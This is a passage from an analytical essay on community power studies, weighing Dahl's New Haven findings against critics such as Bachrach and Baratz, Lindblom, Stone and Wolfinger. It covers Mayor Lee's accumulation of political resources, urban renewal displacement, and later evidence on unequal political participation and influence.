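Disagreement among businessmen weakens them only when they want the city to act, because each can oppose action separately, without a common plan. Dahl wrote that the notables' main aim was to prevent tax increases, and that they therefore opposed spending on anything beyond minimal traditional services. Their best means of doing so were the mayor and the Board of Finance. He added that New Haven's mayors had found it expedient to appoint businessmen to the Board to "create confidence in their financial policies".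 This is indirect influence in Dahl's sense, since the mayors considered how business would react when they chose officials.

Property assessments were a sensible place to look for the effects of business influence. The city taxed property on its assessed value, so raising a factory's assessment shifted part of the tax bill to its owners from homeowners, who had far more votes. The fifty largest owners held nearly a third of the assessed value and would have paid nearly $1 million of every extra $3 million in property tax. Dahl used past changes in rates and assessments to judge how well business had protected itself. These changes can show whether its tax burden was rising or falling, but not how heavy the burden would have been if mayors had stopped worrying about businessmen's confidence.

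Dahl also conceded that no local demand had yet seriously threatened business. Nobody in New Haven was seriously trying to double the tax on factories, for example, or to take over the electric company. Dahl's 1958 test needs real disagreement, so his study could not show whether business would have won on the questions that might have hurt it most.

Bachrach and Baratz thought that the lack of a contest might be the result of power. They argued that power has two faces. People exercise it by participating openly in decisions, and also by sustaining the values and procedures that keep some issues out of public debate. They later called this second face making nondecisions. They added that a group might dominate without realizing it, simply because no one had ever seriously challenged its position.

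Dahl had partly anticipated this in 1958, when he allowed that an elite might influence ideas so thoroughly as to create a false consensus. He maintained, however, that the only way to confirm such influence was to examine concrete decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that an issue someone has successfully kept off the agenda produces no decision to examine.

Bachrach and Baratz were right that Dahl's method could not detect this kind of power, but that is not evidence that anyone in New Haven had it. People may leave business alone because they are content, because they have given up hope of changing anything, or because they have never considered an alternative. Only the last two reasons would support Bachrach and Baratz, and even then one would have to show that business helped cause them.

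### The need for investment

Charles Lindblom, a colleague of Dahl's at Yale who had once shared his pluralist views, proposed a different source of business influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners and managers decide whether to build factories and hire workers. A government can forbid some of their actions, but it can't order them to invest. Officials who need jobs and growth must therefore offer inducements, and they will consider what business wants even if no businessman contacts them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business.

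If he was right, the notables' absence from most public offices is weak evidence about whether policy favoured them. Policy could have favoured them even if they had no secret committee or shared opinions. A firm that moved elsewhere for lower taxes might affect the city's policy without intending to.

Macy's, a New York department store company with no place in local society, had influence in New Haven because the city had cleared land and needed a large shop to put on it. According to an account cited in *Power in New Haven*, the rebuilding of the city centre looked likely to fail in the mid-1960s until Lee persuaded Macy's to open a branch. One of his administrators, who had seemed anxious during the negotiations, admitted afterwards that it would have been "just awful" to lose the store.

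The same article quotes the housing writer Charles Abrams, who complained that the profit motive operated as the "undesignated but effective legislator" in federal renewal. Renewal needed private developers to build on the cleared land, and they preferred offices, shops and expensive housing because these were profitable. Even if Lee was as skilful and independent as Dahl believed, the projects he could complete may still have been mostly ones that someone expected to profit from.

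The political scientist Clarence Stone generalised the idea in *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making* (1980). He used the term "systemic power" for the way lasting features of the economy and society give some groups advantages that predispose officials to favour them. A mayor needs investment, credit, expertise and the cooperation of large organisations, and people in the upper ranks of society control most of these. The mayor may favour these people without being threatened or asked, and without thinking of it as a favour.

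An obvious objection to Stone's idea of systemic power is that it doesn't distinguish power from good fortune. Farmers benefit when it rains, but we don't say that they have power over the weather. The comparison is not quite fair to Stone, because a mayor, unlike the weather, responds to what he expects people to do. But the objection does show that systemic power is a poor answer to Dahl's question if he was asking who makes things happen. It is a better answer to the question of whose interests a city's policies are likely to serve.

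The need for investment is also a matter of degree. Stone and Whelan note that Lee's Redevelopment Agency was funded mainly by federal and foundation grants and answered to him instead of the aldermen. It therefore depended less on local taxpayers and bankers for its budget than most city departments did, but it still needed private buyers for its land.

Stone and Whelan also argue that Dahl tested who made the major explicit decisions, whether the same people did so in every field, and who became mayor, but only assumed that politics was largely independent of the economy and that the outcomes of decisions indicate who has power. In their view, Lee's Commission was New Haven's version of an alliance between city hall and business that also appeared after the war in Chicago, Boston, Pittsburgh and St Louis.

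One comparison within New Haven gives their view some support. Lee rebuilt the centre with the "muscles" behind him, but he could not win approval for a new city charter that would have strengthened his office. If his own skill had been enough, we might expect him to have succeeded at both. But the projects differed in many other ways. For example, redevelopment came with federal money, and a new charter would have taken powers from other politicians.

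### Wolfinger's reply

By 1971 the idea of nondecisions was popular, but Wolfinger found that no one, including the two men who introduced it, had done research explicitly on the subject. He thought this was because the idea depended on unrealistic assumptions about politics, it required evidence that was hard or impossible to collect, and even the evidence researchers could collect would not show who had power.

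Wolfinger's sharpest criticism was that Bachrach and Baratz had stretched the term "nondecision" until it covered everything. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), a book based partly on research in Baltimore, they defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. Wolfinger remarked that a decision-maker would then make a nondecision every time he won. Their Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They also included the main business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that it deepened the division between middle-class and militant black residents. No evidence could count against a theory in which business protects its position whether it opposes integration or supports it.

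Wolfinger also showed that rich people may keep quiet out of weakness. In Seattle, the sociologist Delbert Miller had used the reputational method to identify a power structure of big businessmen. The most important local issue at the time was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions from making membership a condition of employment. Most of Miller's leading influentials wanted the law, but they anticipated other people's reactions and were afraid to support it publicly. The law failed.

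He also denied that any mayor with business support could easily have made redevelopment succeed. At the end of 1963, fourteen years after the federal programme began, 29 per cent of American cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people had no project under way. This is good evidence that redevelopment required more than federal money, but it supports the case for Lee's skill only if business leaders in those cities wanted renewal as much as New Haven's did.

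Wolfinger was right that a theory has to rule something out, but his own work shows that he was too pessimistic about the evidence. He learned by watching Lee that the mayor worried about voters. An observer in the same office could also have noted which plans Lee abandoned because he expected the bankers to object. Such notes would bear directly on the dispute over the Commission, where it is unknown what Lee would have proposed if he had not needed its approval. They would not reveal demands that never occurred to anyone.

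### Whose preferences prevailed in Lawrence

Another way around the problem is to ask who wanted a policy rather than who proposed it. Schumaker (1991) did this in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, a study of 29 issues from the 1980s in Lawrence, Kansas. He included routine matters and nonissues as well as the main controversies. He used extensive interviews and surveys to estimate what elected representatives, economic elites, city staff, activists and ordinary citizens wanted on each issue, then compared their preferences with what the city did.

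Comparing outcomes in Lawrence with what business wanted comes closer to Dahl's 1958 test than his own count of leaders does. If business had ruled through agents, or by making officials afraid to offend it, outcomes should have matched its preferences even when no businessman took part.

Schumaker found that economic elites had less power than elected representatives and citizens did. He also found frequent divisions along lines such as class, in which the more advantaged side usually won. The two results are compatible, because an economic elite is a handful of people while the advantaged side of a class division can include a large part of the city. Schumaker thought these inequalities had, at least arguably, legitimate explanations. Thirty years later, he acknowledged that some readers had found this view rather apologetic for a book with "critical" in its title.

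Matching preferences to outcomes also has a weakness, because people often get what they want without having any influence. Suppose business gets its way on eight issues out of ten, but on six of those eight the mayor and most voters wanted the same thing. Its overall success rate is 80 per cent, but on the four issues where it stood alone it won only twice, or 50 per cent of the time. The second rate is the better guide to its power, though it rests on only four cases.

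If Lindblom is right that officials and voters want growth because they fear losing jobs, they will often prefer what business prefers, and a researcher who compares preferences with outcomes will credit the officials and voters with the influence. Lawrence is also a single university town, and we cannot infer from its results what happened in New Haven thirty years earlier.

"Business" may not be the right unit to score. Developers repeatedly proposed suburban shopping malls that threatened the centre of Lawrence, and the city rejected them during and after Schumaker's study. The developers lost, but downtown shop and building owners got what they wanted.

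## How one political resource is turned into others

Most people who took part in New Haven's public decisions were active in only one kind of decision. Among the leaders and subleaders in public education, 2 per cent were also active in party nominations and 9 per cent in redevelopment. Among those in redevelopment, 3 per cent were also active in nominations. Stone and Whelan list this specialisation among Dahl's key findings.

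The percentages represent very few people. If the leaders and subleaders were roughly the people who held the 131 offices in education and the 435 in redevelopment, and nobody held two offices in the same field, then about three people in education would also have been active in nominations and about twelve in redevelopment. About thirteen people in redevelopment would also have been active in nominations. The twelve who worked in both education and redevelopment would have made up 9 per cent of the education group but less than 3 per cent of the much larger redevelopment group.

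Twelve is still far more than chance would produce. Only one adult in 260 held a redevelopment office, so a person active in education was over twenty times as likely as the average adult to hold one. People who served on one public body were evidently more willing than most to serve on another, or more likely to be invited.

The mayor was the main exception to specialisation. Wrong describes him as the link between party politicians, businessmen, civil servants and experts, each active in their own field.

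### Separate leaders and separate resources

Specialisation is about who takes part in which decisions, and dispersion is about who holds which resources. A city can have either without the other:

| | Different leaders in each field | The same leaders in every field |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispersed resources** | A popular union official picks candidates, a rich banker plans the rebuilding and a respected teacher runs the schools | A popular mayor with little money leads in all three fields by winning other people's help |
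| **Cumulative resources** | Three brothers from the richest and most admired family take one field each | The head of that family leads in all three fields |

If three brothers divided the work in this way, a researcher would find no overlap between the fields, even though one family ran the city. We can therefore learn little about resources from low overlap unless we also know where the specialists come from. According to Wrong, Dahl found that leaders and subleaders ranked somewhat higher in social class than their fellow citizens but did not come from a single stratum. New Haven was therefore unlike the city of the three brothers, though its leaders were not a cross-section of the population.

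Separate leadership can also do harm. Stone and Whelan cite a study of school desegregation by the sociologist Robert Crain, who found that the outcome depended on whether a city's civic elite took part in school politics. The elite took part in Atlanta and Baltimore, where desegregation went peacefully. In Boston and New Orleans the elite stayed out, activists exploited racial hostility to gain support, and the process readily turned violent. Dahl counted the scarcity of notables in New Haven's school politics as evidence that no elite ruled. In a city with a bitter conflict over its schools, the same scarcity might have left that conflict less restrained.

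### Holding, use and skill

A resource gives its holder only the possibility of influence. Dahl remarked that one wealthy man may collect paintings while another collects politicians. Wrong, who repeats the remark, lists some reasons people leave their resources unused: apathy, a distaste for political life, a stronger commitment to other things, and a lack of political confidence. Dahl adds in later chapters that people differ in skill, so two people who put the same money and time into politics can get very different results.

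Dahl made this argument in words, but a simple product captures it:

influence = resources held × share used in politics × skill

The three terms multiply because a person with zero in any of them has no influence. A fortune has no effect on a city's decisions if its owner spends none of it on politics, and effort has no effect if the person has no resources to use.

Suppose a rich notable has ten times the resources of a local politician but takes little interest in public affairs. Skill is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

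| | Resources held | Share used | Skill | Influence | Influence if all resources were in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, inactive notable | 100 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| Poor, active politician | 10 | 80% | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The politician has eight times the notable's influence, but if both used everything they had, the notable would have five times the politician's. Much of the disagreement over New Haven comes from comparing different columns of this table. Dahl counted decision leaders to try to measure actual influence, while many of his critics were thinking of what business could do if it tried.

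The notable could overtake the politician by using a little more than 16 per cent of his resources, but he may not need to if the politician expects him to do so. Wrong argued that people's convictions about what would happen if someone made a demand are proper evidence in a study of power, even if untested. If the politician believes that a new property tax would provoke the notable into using 20 per cent of his resources, he expects an opponent with an influence of 10 against his own 8. The politician may then drop the tax, and the notable can go on using 2 per cent.

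A resource's usefulness also varies by field, so influence has to be calculated separately for each. If only a tenth of the notable's holdings are useful in party nominations, his influence there is at most 5, even if he uses everything he has, while the politician's is still 8.

Skill is the hardest of the three terms to measure. A researcher who sees a poor man defeat a rich one can always say that the poor man was more skilful, but that only restates the result. A better test is to compare people who had the same resources. William Celentano and Richard Lee were both mayor under the same charter, and redevelopment made far more progress under Lee. That suggests Lee was more skilful, but the comparison is imperfect because several outside obstacles disappeared at about the time he took over.

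### What limits each resource

Dahl examined six political resources: social standing, cash and credit, legality, popularity, control over jobs and control over information. Each can help a person get some of the others, and each has its own limits.

High social standing gives people influence over those who want their approval. An invitation to a dance at the Lawn Club might impress a young lawyer who hoped to join, but it was of little use to an alderman whose votes came from an Italian ward. The old families also could not invite many people, because invitations would lose their distinction if everyone received them.

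Money is easier to turn into other resources. It pays for advertising, staff and campaign contributions. But bribery, its most direct use, is illegal, and the secret ballot prevents anyone who buys votes from checking that he got them. Money also seems to have been more useful in New Haven for stopping policies than for starting them. Domhoff, in *Who Rules America?*, summarises Dahl's view that business could often block proposals that directly affected its economic interests but seldom took the initiative.

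Credit can matter much more than cash because a city that cannot borrow may be unable to pay its bills. The political scientists Wallace Sayre and Herbert Kaufman had described New York as a city where groups demanding services had more influence than those who supplied the revenue. In the fiscal crisis of 1975, a Financial Control Board took charge of the city's debt, and, as Stone and Whelan observe, the role of economic elites no longer looked remote or minor. Lenders may have great influence in a fiscal crisis but little in ordinary years, so a study of a single prosperous decade can easily underestimate them.

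Legality is the authority to act officially, as when a mayor appoints a board member or signs a contract. It belongs to the office, so a mayor who loses an election loses it at once. It also extends only as far as the law allows. New Haven's mayor shared control of the budget with the aldermen and the Board of Finance, and he could not lawfully ignore them even after winning by a large margin.

Popularity can win a person office only at an election, and politicians must constantly renew it. It is also hard to transfer from a person to a proposal. New Haven's voters repeatedly re-elected Lee but rejected his new charter.

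People who get jobs through a politician, and often their relatives, have a reason to support that politician. But politicians have a limited number of jobs to give, and filling each one disappoints everyone else who wanted it. The Irish hold on city jobs had given the Republicans their chance to win over Italian voters. Where civil service rules require an examination, a politician may not be able to promise the job at all.

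Someone can control information only when people have few other ways to find things out. Jackson, the newspaper owner, was a conservative Republican, but Lee, a Democrat, kept winning elections. Readers could judge a new road or a demolished street for themselves. Ordinary people find it harder to check expert information. An alderman could see that a district was run-down, but he would have needed to study the federal rules to know whether Lee's staff were right about which plans qualified for a grant.

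These limits make it look difficult to collect all six resources, but it is easier if the resources come through the same people. In a study of Atlanta that Stone and Whelan quote, Stone found that anyone seeking credit, donations, technical expertise, endorsements or media backing was very likely to encounter the civic network around the downtown business elite. A politician there might have to ask one set of people for all five. The network's members did not have to be popular with voters, because popular politicians came to them for help.

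### Slack

Dahl used "slack" to mean the political resources that people have but do not use. He thought New Haven had a great deal of it, because most people cared more about their families, work and friends than about city government. They turned to politics mainly when something threatened those concerns.

Dahl's example was the Hill, a working-class neighbourhood where a businessman planned to put up cheap metal houses. Residents who had paid little attention to politics formed an association, put pressure on their aldermen and got the scheme stopped. Once the danger had passed, most of them went back to their own affairs. During the dispute they had used more of the resources they already had, without becoming richer or better known.

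An example shows why slack makes politics unpredictable. Suppose that 1,000 citizens have 10 units of resources each and normally use 1 per cent of them, or 100 units in total. If fifty of them become angry enough to use half of what they have, they put 250 units into politics, while the other 950 still use 95. One citizen in twenty now accounts for nearly three-quarters of the resources in use, although the distribution of resources has not changed.

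*Who Governs?* reports that a relatively high proportion of New Haven's adults already voted, so less voting power went unused than most other political resources. People had more unused time, money, and capacity to organise and persuade. This is one reason a neighbourhood association could have an effect far greater than its members' votes alone would suggest.

Whether slack protects people depends on why they leave their political resources unused. Someone who ignores politics because he is content can start paying attention when he has a complaint, but someone who thinks officials will never listen may stay out even when he has a serious one. Wrong lists both reasons, and a survey that records only who takes part can't be used to distinguish them. If most of the poorest residents stay out because they think officials won't listen, their unused resources protect them much less than the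 same resources would protect someone who is content.

People also rarely organise on their own. Stone and Whelan quote the political scientist Martin Shefter, who concluded from his study of nineteenth-century New York that ordinary people act politically "within the structure of alternatives established by political elites". He thought that the appeals of competing leaders divided the masses more than any values the masses already held. If he was right, slack is as much an opportunity for ambitious politicians as a reserve for ordinary citizens.

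### How Lee built up his resources

Converting one resource into another was nothing new in New Haven. In the account in *Who Governs?*, the ex-plebes had already turned popularity into office, and office into legality and city jobs. Pyramiding is what happens when a politician does this repeatedly and has more to work with each time. Lee's career shows the steps:

1. **Votes brought office.** Lee lost the election of 1951 by two votes and won in 1953, at his third attempt.
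2. **Office brought legality and appointments.** As mayor he could hire people, fill seats on boards and run the redevelopment programme through an agency that answered to him.
3. **Appointments brought expertise.** He recruited Edward Logue and a capable staff, who could prepare the detailed plans that federal officials required.
4. **Expertise brought federal money.** New Haven eventually received more renewal money per resident than any other city.
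5. **Federal money brought prestige.** It paid for large and visible projects, and Wrong wrote in 1962 that the programme had become the envy of other American cities. Lee borrowed further prestige from the business leaders on his Citizens Action Commission.
6. **Prestige brought more votes.** Lee kept winning elections until he retired at the end of 1969, and each victory let him begin again from a stronger position.

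Some of these links are better established than others. Lee had to win office before he could appoint Logue, but Yale's help and a friendly senator may explain part of the federal money. Voters may also have liked Lee for reasons unrelated to rebuilding.

Lee's method let him gain most of his resources without taking them from others. A politician who gives a job to one supporter has one fewer to give, but winning an election did not use up Lee's popularity, and the federal grants came from outside the city. He could therefore become much more powerful without first taking money or social standing from New Haven's notables, who might have resisted if he had tried.

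Lee also avoided a fight with the older politicians. Stone and Whelan point out that he needed the old politics and the new to coexist. The party organisation still handled nominations and favours, while a separate agency ran redevelopment, so Lee could use the party's votes and the experts' skills without putting either group under the other.

Pyramiding works only if a politician comes out of each round with more than he put in. As an invented example, suppose that every 100 units of popularity bring enough office, expertise, money and prestige to produce 108 units by the next election. After eight two-year terms, the number Lee served, 100 units will have grown to 185. Now suppose that federal grants fall by half and everything that depends on them falls in proportion. Each 100 units then produce only 54, so a mayor who starts the term with 185 ends it with 100, losing the gains of the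 previous eight terms. A leader with a large stock of influence may therefore still be vulnerable if it all depends on a single source.

Mayors also cannot devote all their resources to strengthening their own position. In another article that Stone and Whelan describe, Shefter listed what an urban politician has to do besides win elections: promote the city's economic health, preserve its credit, contain conflicts between groups and keep the peace. These aims often conflict. For example, a wage increase for city workers might win votes but damage the city's credit.

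### Could a converter undo dispersion?

Lee resembles a kind of leader described in Machiavelli's tradition. *Who Governs?* explains that, in this view, a leader who makes full use of his resources serves other people's aims less than they serve his. Such a leader is a danger to a system of dispersed inequalities because he can bring together resources that different people hold. New Haven's pattern of leadership changed within a few years of Lee's election, much faster than the distribution of wealth, schooling and social standing could have changed. Lee had found a new way to combine existing resources and add federal money to them.

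By the late 1950s Mayor Richard Lee had popularity, legal authority, jobs, expert advice, public money and the cooperation of many notables. Unlike the patricians, he was still neither rich nor a member of high society. He controlled most of his resources only as mayor, and his successor would take them over. A patrician who lost an election could keep his land, education and family name, and leave the land and the name to his children.

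Wrong judged that Lee was neither a puppet nor a dictator. Lee led what Dahl called an executive-centred coalition, and his power was limited because bankers, party leaders and university officials could each withdraw their support if he asked for too much. But this limit protected only people whose support he needed. The coalition could still ignore everyone outside it, including the tenants whose homes stood in the way of a new road.

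Dahl thought that rivals with unused resources were one of the main checks on a leader. As a leader gains influence, he gives other people more reason to oppose him, and because of slack, they have spare resources to do it with. The inactive notable in the earlier example can raise his influence from 1 to 10 by using a fifth of his resources. A leader who provokes ten such people at once may face more opposition than he can handle.

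This check works poorly if each opponent waits for another to act, or if the leader moves slowly enough that no single step seems worth a fight. Slack resources can also go to the leader instead of his rivals. *Who Governs?* describes a theory of how this happens, found in Tocqueville and the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In this theory, industry and the growth of cities leave people without secure ties to one another, so they eagerly follow any political entrepreneur who caters to their wishes, and he uses their loyalty to weaken or even destroy his opponents. Dahl noted that the theory came mainly from Europeans writing about Europe, but he thought it too plausible to ignore.

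Elections are a more reliable check because they do not require anyone to organise a revolt. New Haven elected its mayor every two years, and a defeated mayor lost his legal authority, his appointments and his control of federal projects all at once. But a popular mayor can use those same advantages to stay in office. Wrong made the related point that to understand a democracy we must consider what shapes voters' opinions, as well as whether their votes are counted honestly. The check also depends on a serious opposition, and Dahl conceded that New Haven was unusual among American cities in having had two competitive parties for so long.

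The law also limited Lee's power. He needed other bodies to approve budgets and ordinances, and the failure of his proposed charter showed that he could not rewrite the rules on his own authority. But he was already using a separately funded agency to do much of what the existing charter would otherwise have made difficult, so the defeat weakened him less than it might appear.

Dahl's last check was the widespread belief in democracy. If a mayor cancelled an election or ignored a court, his opponents could appeal to principles that nearly everyone professed, and people usually uninterested in politics might join them. But the belief was vague. A survey found almost unanimous support for general democratic principles but less agreement on particular cases, such as whether a communist who had won an election for mayor should take office. Dahl therefore relied a good deal on politicians and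 other active citizens, who knew the rules better and had reasons to defend them. They offer some protection against a leader who openly breaks the rules, but much less against one who gains power within them, as Lee did.

Stone and Whelan argue that Dahl and other pluralists worried less about domination than about power in a highly divided society being too fragmented for anyone to get things done. On this view, someone like Lee was as much a remedy as a threat. New Haven had discussed rebuilding its centre for years before he assembled enough support to do it. If the city had made such coalitions impossible, it would also have been harder to repair its schools or roads.

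Most of these checks apply to people who hold public office. A bank director cannot be voted out at the next city election, and a firm can move its factory without the aldermen's consent. Wrong noted that Dahl often recognised how much such private decisions could affect a community, but concentrated on government. A person who converted private wealth into expertise, publicity and officials' dependence on him would still face rivals, the law and public opinion, but not an election every two years, which was the strongest check on Lee.

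## Cumulative disadvantage and later evidence from the United States

The checks Dahl describes on an ambitious leader work only if the people the leader might harm have some resource for resisting him. Dahl believed that nearly everyone did. His main count cannot confirm this because it covered the richest and most eminent people in the city. Even if different people lead in each resource, the same people may come last in all of them.

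Two new versions of the five-person city show the difference. As before, the figures are each person's rank in wealth, standing and votes, with 5 the highest.

| Person | Cumulation at the bottom | Total | Cumulation at the top | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5, 2, 4 | 11 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| Burke | 4, 5, 2 | 11 | 4, 2, 1 | 7 |
| Cole | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Dunn | 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 2, 1, 4 | 7 |
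| Ellis | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 4, 2 | 7 |

In the city with cumulation at the bottom, Adams, Burke and Dunn each lead in one resource and have to bargain with one another, but none of them needs anything from Ellis. In the city with cumulation at the top, Adams needs nothing from anyone. The average correlation between the resources is 0.3 in both cities, so it does not distinguish them. In the first city, the correlation among the four people above Ellis is −0.4, so a researcher who studied only the leaders there would correctly find that inequalities among them are dispersed.

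Dahl claimed that virtually nobody lacked resources altogether, though he acknowledged in *Who Governs?* that a few citizens who did not vote, and had no influential contact with anyone who did, lacked even indirect influence. New Haven's black residents are the obvious test of his claim. They could vote, but they had never had the economic opportunities that the Irish and Italians had before them.

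### Votes and city jobs

Dahl wrote little about black residents, and *Power in New Haven* criticizes him for almost totally ignoring them. According to *The American Prospect*, he still expected them to follow the ex-plebes because politics could offer black workers government jobs instead of factory jobs where the private economy shut them out.

This argument had some merit. After Lee's two-vote defeat in 1951, both parties had good reason to court even small groups, and if black residents were 5 per cent of the city's adults, they had more than 5,000 potential votes. The Irish had already shown that a minority could benefit from city jobs.

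The Irish had leaders who decided who got the jobs, but black residents apparently had none among the fifty decision leaders of the 1950s, as Burtenshaw noticed. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Census figures put the black share of New Haven's population at about 6 per cent in 1950 and 15 per cent in 1960. Fifty names drawn at random from a city that was 5 per cent black would include no black residents about one time in thirteen. At 10 per cent, this would happen about one time in two hundred. The calculation does not show whether white politicians kept black residents out or whether too few had the money, time and contacts to get started.

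Without leaders of their own, black voters could reward or punish politicians but could only choose among other people's proposals. A city job also helps only one family, and the politician who provides it can give the next job to someone else.

### Who had to move

Redevelopment shows how much influence those votes gave people when their homes were at stake. Residents of the Hill had kept out the metal houses. Oak Street was also part of the greater Hill neighbourhood, but the redevelopment plan there had federal money and the support of the mayor and Yale.

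According to The New Journal's *Demolishing Oak Street* (2022), the clearance displaced 881 families, most of them working class, and 350 businesses. The city helped renters look for affordable housing of reasonable quality, but for some families that meant moving far from the people they knew. Homeowners received the market value of their property, but the plan itself had lowered that value, because people stopped investing in the area and prices plummeted once news of the renewal projects broke. A family whose only wealth was its house therefore lost one of its few resources through a decision in which it had no part.

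Rutgers University–Camden gives almost the same number, 880 households, and places most of them in the "predominately black" Hill. That description may make the displaced residents sound more uniformly black than they were. The best early figures come from the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, whose 1963 report *Family Relocation Under Urban Renewal in Connecticut* covers the city's renewal projects up to September 1962. The report's "nonwhite" category was mostly black but included some Puerto Ricans.

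| New Haven families | White | Nonwhite | Nonwhite share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those whom renewal would displace | 9,215 | 3,325 | 27% |
| Already relocated | 1,084 | 769 | 42% |
| Still to move | 8,131 | 2,556 | 24% |

The last row assumes that the total includes families who had already moved, as it does for Middletown, where the same 122 families appear under both headings. Most of the people whom renewal had displaced or was due to displace were white. Yet nonwhite families were heavily over-represented, at nearly twice their share of the population in the whole programme and nearly three times that share among families already relocated. The city also moved nonwhite families sooner. By September 1962 it had relocated 23 per cent of those on its list, compared with 12 per cent of the white families.

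The plans were very large for a city of this size, and New Haven accounted for 60 per cent of all the families that renewal was due to displace in fourteen Connecticut cities. The city moved fewer families than planned, but QU Journalism's *How New Haven's urban renewal in the 1960s continues to influence the city* cites a total of 7,704 families by 1969, or 22,496 people, about one resident in seven. The figure comes from Mandi Isaacs Jackson's history *Model City Blues* (2008). Most of those displaced had lived in Wooster Square, the Hill and Dixwell.

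Dahl finished his book before most of this happened, so he could not have counted it. Even so, the figure of "several hundred slum dwellers" that Petras found in the book seems too low. At the later average of 2.9 people per family, Oak Street alone would have displaced about 2,600 people. Dahl's figure is about right only if he meant households.

In January and February 1963, interviewers working for the Connecticut Advisory Committee tried to reach 720 relocated families in New Haven and four other cities, and spoke to 351. Among the black families, 36 per cent had needed the local agency to find them a home, compared with 17 per cent of the white families. More than a third of the black families had nobody in paid work. Relocation had rarely preserved racially mixed neighbourhoods. White families tended to move to areas that were all or mostly white, while the overwhelming majority of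 black families moved to areas that were at least half black.

Only 32 of the black families interviewed were from New Haven, so the survey is much better evidence about Connecticut than about the city. It also probably understates the hardship, because the interviewers could not find 186 families, who were no longer at the addresses the relocation offices had supplied. Families that had already had to move again were probably among the worst off.

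Most of these families knew that a relocation officer could help them, but a strikingly high proportion, whatever their race, did not ask about other neighbourhoods. The committee noted that those who most needed help were not asking for it, and that expectations of better housing were low. Their slack seems to have come more from resignation than from contentment. The federal government had required cities since 1954 to provide "decent, safe and sanitary housing" for displaced families, so these families had a legal claim, but it was of little use to those who did not press it.

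### The riot of 1967 and the city's black mayors

In August 1967 a white snack bar owner, Edward Thomas, shot Julio Diaz, who had threatened him with a knife. Crowds broke windows, looted shops, started fires and fought the police, who arrested nearly 400 people, according to the New England Historical Society. *Power in New Haven* misdates the riot to the summer of 1968. It treats the violence as proof that black residents felt left out, and adds that riots "are not usually part of a pluralist model".

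The riot concerned Puerto Rican as well as black New Haven, since Diaz was Puerto Rican and the historical society counts it as the first of a series of Puerto Rican riots in New England. It shows that many people in the country's most generously funded renewal city had little faith in its ordinary politics. It is weaker evidence that they had no other means available, because people with votes and a sympathetic alderman may still riot if they think neither will help.

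Black residents eventually won the mayor's office. John Daniels, a former state senator, was mayor for four years from 1990, and Toni Harp, also from the state senate, was mayor from 2014 to 2020. Together they served ten of the 37 years from 1990 to 2026. Dahl was right that votes could bring office to a group with little money or standing. But Daniels took office nine decades after the Irish had elected Cornelius Driscoll. The American Prospect, writing before Harp's election, thought the city's Hispanic residents were already moving faster towards full political power, and concluded that racial inequalities are cumulative.

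The mayor's office also had less to hand out by then. The Irish had taken over a growing industrial city with jobs and contracts to offer, while Daniels and Harp governed what Domhoff calls one of the poorest cities in the United States. He puts much of the blame on Yale, which had taken valuable land off the tax rolls and paid its staff badly. In 2004 Yale made a voluntary contribution of $4.18 million to the city, less than 0.03 per cent of its endowment a year later, which was just over $15 billion. But factories were also closing in many cities without a Yale, so the university cannot explain all of New Haven's decline. Whatever the cause, black politicians could now win office through votes, as the Irish had, but they had fewer jobs to give once they did.

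Events in 2012 gave Dahl's argument more support. Neighbourhood candidates backed by the union UNITE HERE won enough seats on the 30-member Board of Aldermen to become the strongest force in city politics. Domhoff, a critic of pluralism, reports that the police chief resigned within a week and neighbourhood policing returned. Yale agreed to pay for most of a programme that trained local people for jobs at the university and other employers. Murders fell from 34 in 2011 to 17 in 2012, though a change over one year may have had other causes. Poor neighbourhoods already had the votes, but they got these results only after a national union supplied money and organisation.

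Dahl's claim is true as he worded it, since black residents always had some political resources. But it does not account for how badly off a group can be when it has one resource that is effective only with help from people who have the others.

### Who takes part in politics

Stone and Whelan argue that students of cities should start from this kind of marginality and ask why it persists in a formally democratic system. National surveys provide part of the answer. Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady screened about 15,000 Americans by telephone for *Voice and Equality* (1995) and then interviewed some 2,500 of them at length in 1990. Among people whose families earned at least $75,000 a year, 86 per cent had voted and 56 per cent had contributed to a campaign. Among those whose families earned less than $15,000, the figures were 52 and 6 per cent.

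The rich were therefore less than twice as likely to vote but about nine times as likely to give money. The gap between the two groups in the amount given was even larger, because donors can write larger cheques while each voter has only one vote per election.

The rich had no more free time than the poor, but they tended to have more civic skills, such as being able to run a meeting or write a persuasive letter, because well-paid jobs give people more practice in them. Churches partly made up for this by giving poorer members similar practice, which was especially important for black Americans. This evidence fits neither of Dahl's patterns perfectly. Income, education and skill tended to go together, but time was distributed independently of them, and time without money or skill is probably the least useful of the four.

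Office is even scarcer among working-class people. *Political elites* (Biggs 2024), using figures from Carnes and Lupu, reports that in a typical rich democracy they make up 56 per cent of the labour force and 3 per cent of the national legislature. Their over-representation ratio is about 0.05, compared with 2.2 for everybody else, so a person outside the working class is about forty times as likely to be a legislator. New Haven's notables had an even larger advantage by Dahl's measure, but they were a tiny group, whereas the working class is more than half of the workforce.

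### Whose opinions policy follows

People can take part in politics without getting the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose preferences policy follows, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of the main interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

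With the other groups' preferences held constant, a policy was a good deal more likely to be adopted if the affluent supported it, but support from middle-income people made almost no difference. Many readers concluded that the United States was an oligarchy. That would be strong evidence that inequalities were cumulative, because the people with the most money would also have nearly all the influence.

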